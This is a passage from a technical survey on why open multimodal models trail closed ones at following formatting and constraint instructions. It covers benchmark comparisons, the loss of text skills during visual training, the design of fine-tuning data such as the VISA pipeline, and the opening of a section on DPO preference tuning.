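Chen and colleagues don't sort their models into open and closed. Qwen3.6-Plus solved 21 tasks, and counting it as open would reduce the gap from 10 points to 6. Partial success was common. Kimi met 64.1% of the individual requirements and GPT-5.4 met 76.6%. These requirements mostly concern whether the model applied the rule correctly, so the benchmark can't show which models are better at keeping to a word limit.

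### The gap in months

Small open models of 2026 score about as high on MM-IFEval as GPT-4o did in 2025. Zeng and colleagues report 63.0 for Qwen3.5-9B and 62.6 for MiniCPM-V 4.5, against GPT-4o's 64.6. Qwen3.5-9B scored 60 on perception, 16 points above GPT-4o, but 63.9 on output constraints, almost 8 points below it. MiniCPM-V 4.5 tied with GPT-4o on perception and came closer to it on output constraints, with 68.8. These comparisons are rough because scores for the same model on this benchmark have differed by 10 points between papers.

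Another way to state the gap is as a lag: how long ago did closed models first reach the score that open models have now? If *C(s)* is the best score of any closed model released by date *s*, and *O(t)* the best score of any open model released by date *t*, then

$$\text{lag}(t) = t - \min\{\,s : C(s) \geq O(t)\,\}$$

A lag in months is easier to compare across benchmarks than a difference in points, but it depends on how fast closed models improve. An open model 8 points behind the best closed model lags by four months if the best closed score rises by 2 points a month, but by sixteen months if it rises by half a point a month. On a saturated test, where the top score may rise by only 2 points in a year, a 2-point scoring error changes the lag by a year.

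In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) calculated how far open models lag behind closed ones, using scores published by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. On December 3, 2026, he put the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, about six months behind. These estimates are for general ability, and the lag in following instructions about images could be shorter or longer.

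Video-IFBench gives only a lower limit on the lag between open and closed models. Qwen3.5-397B, released in February 2026, scored lower than Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in November 2025. The lag was therefore at least three months in February, if the test included the best open model of the time. The lag could have been much longer, because Liu and colleagues tested no older closed model that might have reached the same score earlier.

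The lag is longer for small models. The GPT-4o version that Ding and colleagues tested dates from August 2024, and Qwen3.5-9B belongs to a series from February 2026. If the two MM-IFEval scores are comparable, an open model of this size was at least a year and a half behind the best closed model.

### The current leaders

None of the seven comparisons includes the open models Kimi K3.1 Pro, Ergo or Mistral Large 4, or the closed models Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4. Two other benchmarks from 2026, *MM-IFEval-Pro* and VC-IFEval, don't measure the gap because their main results cover only open models (for example, He and colleagues report 67.3% for Qwen2.5-VL-32B on VC-IFEval). The gaps of about 8 points therefore describe models from late 2025 and early 2026, and the gap between today's leaders may be different.

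Someone choosing a model could run the candidates on MM-IFEval's output constraints and on VCIFBench, after checking that each candidate accepts images and video. Including Gemini 3 Pro or Qwen3.5-397B in the same run would help them compare the new scores with the published ones.

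## Finding out why open models lag

Open models may score lower for several reasons, each of which needs a different remedy. A model may have been trained on too few examples with explicit constraints, or visual training may have damaged its ability to follow them. Its language backbone may have been weak from the start, or it may interpret the image incorrectly. Its developers may also have done less preference tuning and reinforcement learning than developers of closed models do. Testers can check most of these explanations because they can inspect and retrain open models.

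### Too few examples with constraints

Ding and colleagues attribute the gap on MM-IFEval to a scarcity of good open training data for instruction following. They point out that most existing image-and-text training sets teach general knowledge or visual perception. They infer the cause from open models' lower scores and from the fact that training two of them on 23,000 examples with constraints raised their scores by about 10 points.

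Both observations fit the explanation but don't establish it. Extra training can help a model regardless of why it was weak. Outsiders also can't inspect GPT-4o's training data to see whether it contained more constraints. After the extra training, Qwen2-VL-7B still trailed GPT-4o by 12 points, so either 23,000 examples were too few or something else was also missing.

A better test is to train two copies of the same model on the same images, one with format instructions and one without. Shiono, Miyawaki and colleagues did this with 5,000 photographs in *Instruction-Following Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models* (2025). For each photograph, GPT-4 wrote a question and two answers, one following a format instruction taken from IFEval and one written as if there were no such instruction. The researchers trained one copy on the answers that followed instructions, with the instructions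 included, and the other copy on the remaining answers.

They then tested both copies on text classification with prescribed labels. For a movie review, for example, the model must answer only "positive" or "negative". In harder versions, the labels are "foo" and "bar", or "positive" and "negative" swap meanings, so the model has to give a different answer than it normally would. The score measures how many words the answer shares with the correct label. "The movie review is positive" contains the label but scores only 0.4 out of 1 because of the extra words.

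The copy trained with format instructions scored higher with both backbones tested. This is direct evidence that leaving constraints out of the training data hurts performance, although only for the narrow skill of giving a bare label. It can't show what closed developers put into their data.

### What visual training does to the backbone

To see what visual training does to a text model that already followed instructions, a tester can remove the vision encoder afterwards and give the language model text-only requests. Choi, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Text Capability Loss in Vision-Language Adaptation*, did this for 17 open multimodal models. They compared each one's share of fully met IFEval prompts with that of a text-only reference model. Sixteen of the 17 scored lower than their reference. Ten of the results are shown here:

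| Multimodal model | Text-only reference | Change on IFEval (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | Qwen3-30B-A3B | +1.7 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | Qwen3-8B | −1.8 |
| MiniCPM-V 4.5 | Qwen3-8B | −4.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3-8B | −5.4 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | Qwen2-7B | −7.9 |
| InternVL3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | −8.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | −9.6 |
| Ovis2-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | −17.9 |
| Molmo2-O-7B | Olmo-3-7B | −18.7 |
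| Idefics3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | −22.7 |

Knowledge was much less affected. In the six pairs that Choi and colleagues examined most closely, scores on two tests of knowledge and reading comprehension never fell by more than 2.3 points, and some rose, so a developer who ran only such tests would miss the damage.

The failures involved many kinds of requirements. Qwen2.5-VL-7B failed 91 prompts that its reference passed, and passed 39 that its reference failed. Punctuation rules, mostly a ban on commas, appeared in 28 of those 91 prompts. Molmo2-O-7B more often broke rules about layout, such as the number of sections or bullet points. One model was asked to include the phrase "My answer is maybe" but wrote only "My answer".

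The reference is not always the exact model the developers started from, so other changes could explain part of these differences. Choi and colleagues therefore also trained two copies of Qwen2.5-3B, one on images and one on text, with the same number of steps and learning rate. The original model passed 59.9% of IFEval prompts. The copy trained on images fell to 36.8% after 1,000 steps and recovered to 43.6% by the end. The copy trained on text ended at 55.8%.

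That comparison doesn't show whether the images caused the decline, because the two copies were also trained on different kinds of request. The first learned from LLaVA's collection of visual instructions and the second from a general set of text instructions. The experiment by Shiono and colleagues suggests that the requests matter a great deal. When they trained further copies on written captions instead of the photographs, performance still fell if the examples had no format instructions. The only copy that didn't decline was a Llama 2 model trained on text with format instructions.

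Evidence from pretraining also suggests that images need not harm a model's text abilities. *More Than Seeing* (2026) compares models trained on images and text together from the start with matched models trained with the visual content removed. The two groups had nearly the same average score on 15 text benchmarks covering knowledge, reasoning and coding. However, Choi and colleagues found that such abilities can survive while instruction following declines.

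#### How short answers can teach a model to ignore a request

During SFT, training adjusts the model to reduce

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=1}^{L}\log P(w_t \mid w_{<t}, w_V, w_T)$$

which is low when the model finds the example answer probable, given the image *w_V* and the request *w_T*. Suppose the training set has 100,000 questions such as "What color is the bus?", with answers such as "Red", and no request mentions a format. The model can then reduce its loss by making short answers likely whenever there is an image. Nothing in the data penalizes it for ignoring a format request, because the data contain none. When a user later asks for three bullet points about the bus, the request competes with a habit that every training step has strengthened.

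InstructBLIP's terse answers fit this account. Training on conversational data can instead make answers too wordy. LLaVA-Instruct-150K, the original LLaVA training set, contains no explicit format instructions, according to Shiono and colleagues. After training on it, their model answered a request for only a label with "The sentiment of the movie review is positive". If each training question stated the expected format, the wording of the request would help predict the answer, so training would encourage the model to use it.

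#### A warning sign inside the backbone

Choi and colleagues also propose a mechanism. To produce each token, a model's attention heads spread weights that sum to 1 over the tokens so far. Many heads put most of their weight on one early token that carries little information, a pattern called an attention sink. If *a* is the share of attention on that token, the strength of the sink is

$$S = \operatorname{median}\,\log\frac{a}{1-a}$$

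taken over heads, positions and the last ten or so layers. Qwen3-8B has an *S* of 2.36, which corresponds to 91% of the attention, and Qwen2.5-7B has 1.18, or 76%. According to Choi and colleagues, visual training disrupts weak sinks, and the model then tracks the exact wording of its answer less reliably. Across the 17 pairs, models whose backbones had stronger sinks generally lost less, with a rank correlation of 0.88. Measuring *S* takes seconds and requires no visual training, so a developer could use it to choose a backbone.

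The evidence that weak sinks cause the loss is less convincing. Thirteen of the 17 models have a Qwen text model as their reference, so the pattern rests largely on one family of backbones. InternVL3-8B and Ovis2-8B share a reference model and therefore have the same *S*, yet one lost twice as much as the other, so the training recipe must matter too. In the 3B experiment, the score had already dropped by 23 points after 1,000 steps, when the sink was stronger than at the start. The score then recovered slightly while the sink weakened. *S* may predict which backbones are at risk without causing the loss.

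#### Can the loss be undone?

Shiono and colleagues added their 5,000 examples with format instructions to LLaVA-Instruct-150K, making up about 3% of the mix, and instruction-following scores rose with both backbones. With Llama 3.1, the share of label words found somewhere in the answers hardly changed, from 66.9% to 67.4%, so the improvement came almost entirely from leaving out extra words. With Llama 2, that share rose from 49.9% to 59.8%, so the model also chose the right label more often.

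Ordinary text data can help as well, though perhaps not enough. *Multimodal Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) describes Basque models trained on a mix with 17% text-only instructions. The text reduced the loss on a Basque trivia test, but a considerable loss remained. *MLAN* (2024) makes text the main source of instruction training, on the view that skills learned from text carry over to images.

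Another option, which takes less compute, is to merge the weights of the trained backbone with those of the original. *Training-Free Mitigation of Language Reasoning Degradation After Multimodal Instruction Tuning* (2024) reports that merging counteracts losses in language reasoning. Choi and colleagues tried seven merging settings on two models, and none restored the lost IFEval performance. The mildest settings did little further damage. Both results can be right, because a merged model may reason better and still fail to follow an instruction such as avoiding commas.

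### A weaker or smaller backbone

The LLaVA-NeXT family seems to show a clear effect of size. On MIA-Bench, Qian and colleagues report a strong correlation between the size of the backbone and the score:

| LLaVA-NeXT model | Overall score | Length limits |
|---|---|---|
| 7b | 62.3 | 68.0 |
| 13b | 69.2 | 69.9 |
| 34b | 75.6 | 83.5 |
| 110b | 79.8 | 84.9 |

But the four models also differ in their backbones. The two smallest use Vicuna, and the two larger ones use other text models. On length limits, nearly all the improvement came between 13b and 34b, where the backbone family changed. Going from 7b to 13b added 2 points, and going from 34b to 110b added 1. For this skill, the choice of text model may have mattered more than size. Yi-VL-34b, another open model with 34 billion parameters, scored only 53.9 overall.

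A cleaner test changes the backbone and keeps the visual training the same. Shiono and colleagues did this with similarly sized Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 models. After identical training on LLaVA-Instruct-150K, the Llama 3.1 version included 66.9% of the label words in its answers, compared with 49.9% for the Llama 2 version. A better backbone evidently helps. However, *Training-Free Mitigation* found that stronger text models lost more of their language reasoning during visual training, so some of the advantage may disappear.

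Multimodal models did not always rank the same on MIA-Bench, which uses images, as on IFEval, which doesn't, so the language backbone alone does not explain how well they follow instructions.

#### Is there a gap without images?

If closed models also lead on text-only requests, images can't fully explain the gap. *COMPLEXIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested five closed and nine open models on text conversations. The format part has 1,245 conversations of four to ten user turns, with one to three constraints stated during the conversation. A program checks the final answer. The other part has 1,471 tasks with requirements such as a tone, a persona or an audience, and its scores are averages over three judge models. The table gives the percentage of tasks in which a model met every requirement, for ten of the 14 models.

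| Model | Format | Tone, persona, audience |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (closed) | 48.4 | 72.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (closed) | 36.2 | 70.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (closed) | 31.5 | 76.5 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 28.8 | 64.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 27.5 | 65.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (closed) | 26.2 | 71.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (closed) | 25.6 | 69.7 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 23.5 | 61.8 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 22.2 | 63.7 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 18.2 | 60.1 |

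The best closed model led the best open one by 20 points on format and by 11 on the other requirements. But the two best open models beat both versions of Claude Sonnet on format, and much of the closed models' overall lead comes from Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The comparison also gave closed models an advantage, because they ran with thinking on while the open models ran with it off. The one exception was GPT-OSS 120B, which can't turn thinking off and ran at medium effort. When Xu and colleagues turned thinking on for Qwen3.5 27B, its format score rose from 22.3% to 37.6%, above Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Its gap with Gemini 3.1 Pro shrank from 26 points to 11. Scaling Qwen3.5 from 4 to 27 billion parameters had added only about 7 points.

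Task selection may also favor closed models. Xu and colleagues kept a task only if GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6, both closed models, solved it within eight attempts, so the test contains no task that only an open model could solve. Empty answers have a smaller effect in the opposite direction. Closed models returned 246 of them on the format part, about 4% of their total, and each counted as a failure.

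Some gap therefore exists without images, at least between the best closed model and open models of up to 120 billion parameters. With thinking on for both, the gap is probably nearer 10 points than 20. Qwen3.5-27B trailed Gemini 3 Pro by 17 points on Video-IFBench, but the tests are too different to attribute the difference between the two gaps to video.

### Misreading the picture

Weak perception can explain little of the gap on MM-IFEval, since GPT-4o and the best open model almost tied on the perception-level questions. Training results support this conclusion. Preference tuning raised LLaVA-NeXT-Llama3-8B's score on output constraints by 13 points but left its perception score unchanged at 21.0, so weak perception had not been holding back its output-constraint score.

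Closed models were not always better at interpreting images in 2024 either. On MIA-Bench's perspective category, which tests questions about what somebody in the picture can see, the small open LLaVA-NeXT-7b scored 90.0, while GPT-4v scored 59.2 and Claude 3 Opus 65.0. The larger LLaVA-NeXT-13b scored only 77.5, so these figures probably rest on few items.

Perception is a more plausible cause in the video tests of 2026, where even large open models often chose the wrong branch of a conditional instruction. But a model can choose the wrong branch because it misread the video or because it mishandled the condition. Giving the model a written description of the video would show which error it made. If it then picks the right branch, it had misread the video; otherwise, better vision won't help.

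### Less tuning, or copying from stronger models

Preference tuning and reinforcement learning both improve open models' instruction following, but this doesn't prove that closed developers do more of either. Testing that would require a closed model's checkpoints from before and after each stage, which closed developers rarely release. Causes are also hard to separate when comparing open models. InternVL3.5-8B and Qwen3-VL-8B, which lost relatively little on IFEval, both went through reinforcement learning after SFT, but they also share the reference model Qwen3-8B, which has a strong attention sink. Either the reinforcement learning or the reference model could explain their smaller losses.

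Open developers have often saved effort by training on the answers of stronger closed models, as LLaVA's developers did with GPT-4. In 2023, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues argued in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* that this approach has narrow limits. They trained text models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged the models' answers competitive with ChatGPT's, but the models closed little or none of the gap on tasks that the training answers barely covered. They had learned ChatGPT's style but not its factual accuracy. The paper concluded that open developers should work on better base models.

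Exact formatting may be one of the easier things to copy, since much of it is style. Qian and colleagues trained LLaVA-NeXT-13b on about 5,000 instructions with answers written by GPT-4v. The model's score on length limits rose from 69.9 to 86.8, almost level with GPT-4v's 87.6. Its math score rose from 48.6 to 60.9, still far below GPT-4v's 85.6, and its score for reading text from images fell by 3 points. This is roughly what Gudibande and colleagues would have predicted, although GPT-4o judged the answers and may have scored those that resembled GPT-4v's higher.

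Ding and colleagues took the answers for their training set from an open model, InternVL2.5-78B-MPO, and discarded those that met too few constraints. Their gains of about 10 points therefore can't come from directly imitating a closed model.

### A diagnostic procedure

A tester who has an open multimodal model, its original text backbone and access to a closed model can narrow down the cause with four runs on the same instructions:

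1. Give both multimodal models the image and the full instruction.
2. Replace the image with a written description and run both models again.
3. Give the description and the instruction to the original backbone.
4. Bring back the image, drop the constraints, and check only whether both models' answers are correct.

A person should write the descriptions and include every detail that the task and constraints depend on, such as the number of chairs, but not the finished answer. The closed model gets the descriptions too, because they may make the task easier for any model.

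Let *C*, *O* and *B* be the instruction pass rates of the closed model, the open model and the open model's original backbone, with a subscript *I* for the image and *D* for the description. The gap then splits into three parts:

$$C_I - O_I = \big[(C_I - O_I) - (C_D - O_D)\big] + (B_D - O_D) + (C_D - B_D)$$

The bracketed term is the part of the gap that disappears when the image is removed. The second term is the instruction-following ability the backbone lost during visual training, and the third is the gap between the backbone and the closed model before that training.

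The following numbers are invented. Suppose a firm tests 300 instructions about photographs of shop shelves:

| Run (invented results) | Closed model (%) | Open model (%) | Original backbone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image, with constraints: instructions passed | 60 | 32 | – |
| Description, with constraints: instructions passed | 64 | 45 | 53 |
| Image, without constraints: answers correct | 91 | 89 | – |

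The open model trails the closed model by 28 points when both receive images, and by 19 points (45 against 64) when they receive descriptions instead, so 9 points of the gap depend on the image. The open model's original backbone scores 53 with descriptions, which means 8 of the remaining 19 points were lost in visual training. The other 11 are the difference between the original backbone and the closed model.

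The 9 points are more likely to come from a habit that the image sets off, such as giving the short answers the open model learned from visual questions, than from poor vision. The last row shows that, without constraints, the open model answers almost as many questions about the photographs correctly as the closed one. If it had answered only 70% correctly, poor vision would be the better explanation.

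The 9-point estimate is uncertain because it is based on 300 instructions. It combines four pass rates, and if these came from separate samples, its standard error would be almost 6 points. Comparing the models item by item should reduce that error, but it would still be worth testing more instructions before the firm pays for new training data.

The procedure is also limited when the original text model is unavailable. The developer may not have released the exact model it started from, or the multimodal model may have been trained on images and text from the beginning and so have no text-only original. In either case, the tester can measure only two parts, the one that depends on the image and the remainder.

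The runs also can't show why the original backbone was 11 points behind. Running a larger model from the same family on the descriptions would show how much size could contribute. To test for missing constraint data, the firm could train one copy of the backbone on examples with constraints and another on the same examples without them. Adding preference tuning to a third copy would show what that stage contributes.

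## Supervised fine-tuning and the mix of training data

If an open model was trained on too few examples with constraints, developers can write more and fine-tune the model on them. Such fine-tuning raised scores by about 10 points in 2024 and 2025, but in 2026 the same kind of data helped a newer model much less and made some models worse at identifying what an image shows.

### Who writes the answers

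Like a test item, a training example has an image, a task and a few added constraints. It also needs an answer that meets those constraints. If the request allows 50 words and the example answer has 70, the model learns that it can ignore the limit.

Qian and colleagues took 1,000 photographs and had GPT-4v write five instructions for each, from basic to complex. They cleaned up the instructions by hand and had GPT-4v answer them. They checked 100 of the answers, and 90 followed the whole instruction. The 5,000 examples by Shiono and colleagues were a little noisier, since 83 of 100 sampled examples followed the format instruction.

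Later projects took their answers from open models. Ding and colleagues built MM-IFInstruct-23k with answers from InternVL2.5-78B-MPO, keeping those that met at least 80% of the constraints in the instruction. Each instruction has 3 to 12 constraints, so an answer must meet all of them if there are three or four, but may miss one if there are five to nine, and up to two if there are ten or more.

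VC-IFInstruct is a set of 10,000 examples with image-grounded constraints, and He and colleagues used Qwen2.5-VL-32B to write its answers. Two annotators checked 200 of the answers and judged 84% valid. An answer counted as valid if it met at least 83% of its constraints, or five out of six.

### Gains and costs

| Base model | Training set | Test | Before → after | Largest loss on other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
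| LLaVA-NeXT-13b | 5,000 examples by Qian and colleagues | MIA-Bench | 69.2 → 78.9 | LLaVA-Bench, 85.8 → 83.4 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Llama3-8B | MM-IFInstruct-23k | MM-IFEval | 39.7 → 49.2 | MMBench, 72.5 → 69.3 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | MM-IFInstruct-23k | MM-IFEval | 42.0 → 52.3 | OCRBench, 86.7 → 81.8 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Llama3-8B | VC-IFInstruct | VC-IFEval | 50.1 → 53.3 | POPE, 87.2 → 87.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | VC-IFInstruct | VC-IFEval | 57.3 → 63.0 | MMVet, 67.2 → 65.6 |
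| Qwen3.5-4B | MM-IFInstruct-23k | MM-IFEval | 60.8 → 60.8 | not given |
| Qwen3.5-4B | VISA, 15,668 examples | MM-IFEval | 60.8 → 63.9 | HallusionBench, 56.0 → 54.1 |

Ding and colleagues made their training set and MM-IFEval with the same pipeline and the same 32 types of constraint, which probably helped Qwen2-VL-7B's score on that benchmark. But the model also gained 7.2 points on MIA-Bench and 5.2 on the text-only IFEval, so at least some of what it learned carried over to other tests. The gain on MM-IFEval came entirely from output constraints, where the score rose from 42.7 to 57.0, while the perception score fell from 40 to 38.

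OCRBench tests how well a model reads text in images. Supervised fine-tuning raised Qwen2-VL-7B's error rate on it from 13.3% to 18.2%. For a firm that extracts JSON from photographed invoices, that loss outweighs the gain in formatting. LLaVA-NeXT-Llama3-8B had no such loss, though it read text far worse to begin with. Preference tuning on the same material did not reduce Qwen2-VL-7B's reading accuracy.

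Training on image-grounded constraints helps only partly with text constraints, and vice versa. VC-IFInstruct raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score on VC-IFEval by 5.7 points, closing more than half the gap to the 32-billion-parameter model that generated the training answers. It added only 0.7 points on MM-IFEval and 0.2 on IFEval. He and colleagues found that MM-IFInstruct-23k, whose constraints mostly concern the text, raised the same model from 57.3 to 60.1 on VC-IFEval. This gain was about half that from VC-IFInstruct, although MM-IFInstruct-23k has more than twice as many examples.

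### Adding 150,000 ordinary examples

Developers rarely train on constraints alone. Qian and colleagues tested a mix of their 5,000 examples and LLaVA-Instruct-150K, the general visual dataset that made models wordy in Shiono and colleagues' experiments. The first eight rows below are MIA-Bench categories.

| | LLaVA-NeXT-13b | 5,000 constraint examples | The same plus 150,000 general ones |
|---|---|---|---|
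| Length limits | 69.9 | 86.8 | 74.7 |
| Mention | 75.0 | 81.0 | 66.4 |
| Genre | 82.1 | 88.0 | 80.0 |
| Math | 48.6 | 60.9 | 53.7 |
| Grammar | 64.8 | 71.3 | 74.2 |
| Description | 86.8 | 86.9 | 88.6 |
| Perspective | 77.5 | 84.2 | 100.0 |
| Reading text | 75.8 | 72.7 | 80.8 |
| MIA-Bench total | 69.2 | 78.9 | 78.9 |
| TextVQA | 64.3 | 63.2 | 54.2 |
| VQAv2 | 82.8 | 82.6 | 77.9 |

The extra data left the total score unchanged, but the model lost most of its earlier gain on length limits and became worse than the untrained model at following instructions to mention or avoid particular things. It is unclear how the total stayed the same, since description, the category with the most weight, rose by less than 2 points while four other categories fell by 7 to 15. The large rise in the perspective category is probably based on few items.

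TextVQA and VQAv2 consist of short questions about images, with short expected answers. Part of the decline there could be due to correct answers being marked wrong for being too wordy. That can't explain all of it, because the score on LLaVA-Bench, which has open-ended questions, also dropped from 83.4 to 75.8.

Constraint examples made up about 3% of this mix, the same share as in the mix that improved format following for Shiono and colleagues. Compared with general data alone, their mix slightly lowered the LLaVA-Bench score for general visual chat with the Llama 2 backbone, from 50.4 to 49.4, and raised it with Llama 3.1, from 45.4 to 49.0. The two experiments are compatible because a 3% share of constraint examples is better than none, even though the other 97% of the data can still undo much of what they teach.

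Neither experiment isolates the effect of the share of constraint examples. Qian and colleagues' mixed set had 31 times as many examples as the small one, so the longer training could have caused the worse results. A cleaner test would fix the total at, say, 100,000 examples, train separate copies with 0%, 3%, 10% and 30% constraint examples, and report results for length limits, perception and short-answer questions separately, because gains and losses can cancel out in a total score.

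### VISA: writing examples for the model's weak points

Most pipelines write an example, check it and throw it away if it fails. VISA, the system built by Zeng and colleagues, tries to repair the example and learn from the failure. The open model Qwen3.5-27B writes the data. The smaller Qwen3.5-4B is the target, the model that will train on it. Each round goes as follows:

1. Qwen3.5-27B analyzes an image and rules out constraint types that make no sense for it, such as spatial relations in a close-up portrait. It can also propose new types, each with its own checker. A new type joins the list only if its checker passes a trial run.
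2. VISA draws a set of constraints, favoring types that are still rare in the data and types that the target often fails. Qwen3.5-27B writes four candidate instructions, and VISA keeps the one that differs most from those it has already accepted.
3. Qwen3.5-27B answers the instruction, and programs or judge models check every constraint. After a failure, it receives a diagnosis and edits the answer. If the instruction doesn't fit the image, it rewrites the instruction or simplifies the constraints. VISA allows up to three repairs.
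4. The target answers each accepted instruction as well. VISA records which constraints it broke and uses this record when it draws constraints in later rounds.

To choose among the candidates in step 2, VISA converts each instruction *Q_i* into a vector *e_{Q_i}*, called an embedding, and compares it with the vectors *e_p* of the accepted instructions *P*:

$$i^* = \arg\max_{i}\;\min_{p \in P}\;\mathrm{dist}(e_{Q_i}, e_p)$$

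It compares each candidate with the most similar instruction already accepted, and keeps the candidate only if the two are very different. This prevents the set from filling up with near-copies.

After 126 rounds, VISA had 15,668 examples with an average of 4.9 constraints each. About 65% had passed at the first attempt. The other 35% passed only after repair, so a pipeline without a repair step would have discarded them. With a single copy of Qwen3.5-27B running, each accepted example took around 20 seconds, so the whole set would take more than three and a half days.

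Zeng and colleagues then added VISA's parts one at a time and fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on the data from each version.

| Training data for Qwen3.5-4B | Output constraints | Perception | MM-IFEval overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.7 | 55.0 | 60.8 |
| Written and filtered once | 64.9 | 46.0 | 60.2 |
| With repair | 65.6 | 48.0 | 61.2 |
| With repair and memory of earlier rounds | 67.1 | 51.0 | 63.1 |
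| Full VISA | 67.2 | 54.0 | 63.9 |
| MM-IFInstruct-23k | 65.7 | 46.0 | 60.8 |

Every addition helped, but some gains were tiny, and the last amounts to three more perception questions out of 100. Data written in a single pass lowered perception by 9 points, and VISA recovered nearly all of that loss. VISA's 3.1-point lead over MM-IFInstruct-23k comes mostly from perception, which accounts for about 2 points, while output constraints account for about 1. On seven general visual tests, the average rose slightly, from 70.5 to 71.0.

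It is less clear that aiming at the target model's failures worked. Of the finished examples, 82.6% were easy for the target, and it broke only 5.6% of the constraints in the set. On MM-IFEval, which has about as many constraints per question, it scored 62.7 on output constraints, so VISA's constraints must be much easier than the test's, or VISA's checkers more lenient. In a manual audit, people agreed with about 95% of the judge's verdicts, but that means little if nearly all the verdicts were "met".

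The target failed most often at counting (11.6%), wording (10.2%) and format (8.1%). Only two of the 234 constraint types that VISA created belonged to these three groups; most concerned visible attributes, spatial relations or the structure of the answer. Only about 2,730 examples contained a constraint that the target broke. Zeng and colleagues argue that the easy examples, in which it broke none, keep common behavior stable. Training a copy of the target on the 2,730 alone would test this.

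### Why the same data stopped helping

Fine-tuning on MM-IFInstruct-23k raised Qwen2-VL-7B's MM-IFEval score by 10 points in 2025 but left Qwen3.5-4B's unchanged in 2026. Qwen3.5-4B's score stayed flat partly because its 3-point gain on output constraints and 9-point loss on perception cancel out in the benchmark's weighted average. The 3-point gain, however, is far below the 14 points that Qwen2-VL-7B gained on output constraints.

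One likely reason is that newer models have already learned what this data teaches. Qwen3.5-4B started at 62.7 on output constraints, above the 57.0 that Qwen2-VL-7B reached after training. *MM-IFEval-Pro* reports 61.3 for Qwen3-VL-8B before extra training. That model's developers had already trained it with reinforcement learning on tasks that included instruction following. Both models are well below 100 and could still improve, but the data may rarely cover the constraints they still fail.

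The answers may also be too weak for a stronger student model. The 26-billion-parameter version of the model that wrote them scored only 53.5 on output constraints, 9 points below Qwen3.5-4B, though the 78-billion-parameter version may be better. Filtering removes the worst answers, but those that remain can still break a fifth of their constraints. Using a better model to write the answers doesn't solve the problem on its own. In VISA's ablation, training on the single-pass data, which Qwen3.5-27B may also have written, raised the output-constraint score by only 2.2 points and lowered perception just as much.

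That shared loss suggests another explanation, which is that SFT may overwrite skills a model's developers spent a long time training, because it makes the model imitate somebody else's answers. Reinforcement learning on VISA's data, where the model learns from its own answers, raised perception to 59. One could test this explanation within SFT by having Qwen3.5-4B answer each instruction several times and training it only on the answers that pass every check.

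A high starting score doesn't always mean a small gain. In experiments by He and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL-7B started 7 points ahead of LLaVA-NeXT-Llama3-8B on VC-IFEval and still gained more from the same examples, 5.7 points against 3.2. This may be because image-grounded constraints were newer to both models than word limits were. The evidence for fading returns comes from one small new model tested on 100 perception questions, which is too little to conclude that MM-IFInstruct-23k no longer helps 2026 models in general.

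### How much text to keep in the mix

Developers also add text-only examples to protect the language backbone's skills, which visual training can erode. The share of these examples varies widely. *Molmo2* (Clark, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 9.1% of its SFT examples came from Tulu, a set of text instructions. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) gives a share of one third, out of about 1.2 million examples. The *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) gives about 40% and lists instruction following among the abilities the text is meant to preserve. *MindVL* (2025) describes a roughly even mix of text and multimodal data. The *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) gives the highest share of these, with nine text examples for every multimodal one in the first SFT stage.

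Choi and colleagues found that Molmo2-O-7B lost more than three times as much on IFEval as Qwen3-VL-8B, which fits the idea that more text helps. But the two models have different backbones, and the developers of Qwen3-VL also trained its backbone after SFT to imitate a stronger model on text alone, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference is due to the mix. Clark and colleagues set the shares in their mix by hand, based on "empirical tests".

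A training mix can have a large share of text but few examples that teach instruction-following. MindVL's language data came from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, and its SFT set lists 150,000 examples of competition mathematics but only 19,118 from the instruction dataset Tulu, or 0.3% of the total. Anyone training a model to respect word limits should therefore count the examples that contain them, with or without an image.

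Even the share of examples can mislead, because long answers have more tokens and so a larger influence on training. Molmo2's data ranges from multiple-choice questions with one-token answers to video captions of more than 4,000 tokens. For most tasks other than captions, Clark and colleagues give each token of an *n*-token answer a weight of

$$\frac{4}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Each answer then counts in proportion to the square root of its length, so a 100-token answer has 10 times the influence of a one-token answer instead of 100 times. Without some such correction, long descriptions could dominate the training even if a developer included plenty of short, exactly formatted answers.

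Developers also choose between a large training set and a small, carefully selected one. For its closed model Seed1.5-VL, ByteDance cut 1.5 million public SFT examples to about 30,000 and added some 13,000 new ones (*Seed1.5-VL Technical Report*, 2025). Such cuts may hurt exact instruction following. In experiments on text models, *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) found that selected subsets improved results on knowledge and answer quality, but the full set did better on IFEval. The proposed explanation is that a model has to see many kinds of requirement, and a small selection leaves some out. VISA's results are consistent with this. It had a third fewer examples than MM-IFInstruct-23k but many more constraint types, and it scored 1.5 points higher on output constraints, though a difference that small could be chance.

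## Preference tuning

SFT trains a model only on answers it should imitate, whereas preference tuning also uses worse answers. Multimodal studies of constraints mostly use DPO. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) introduced this method as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning with a separate reward model.

### How DPO learns from a pair

The method starts from a common aim in reinforcement learning, which is to earn a high reward without moving far from a reference model, usually the same model before tuning. Rafailov and colleagues measure how far tuning has moved the log-probability of an answer:

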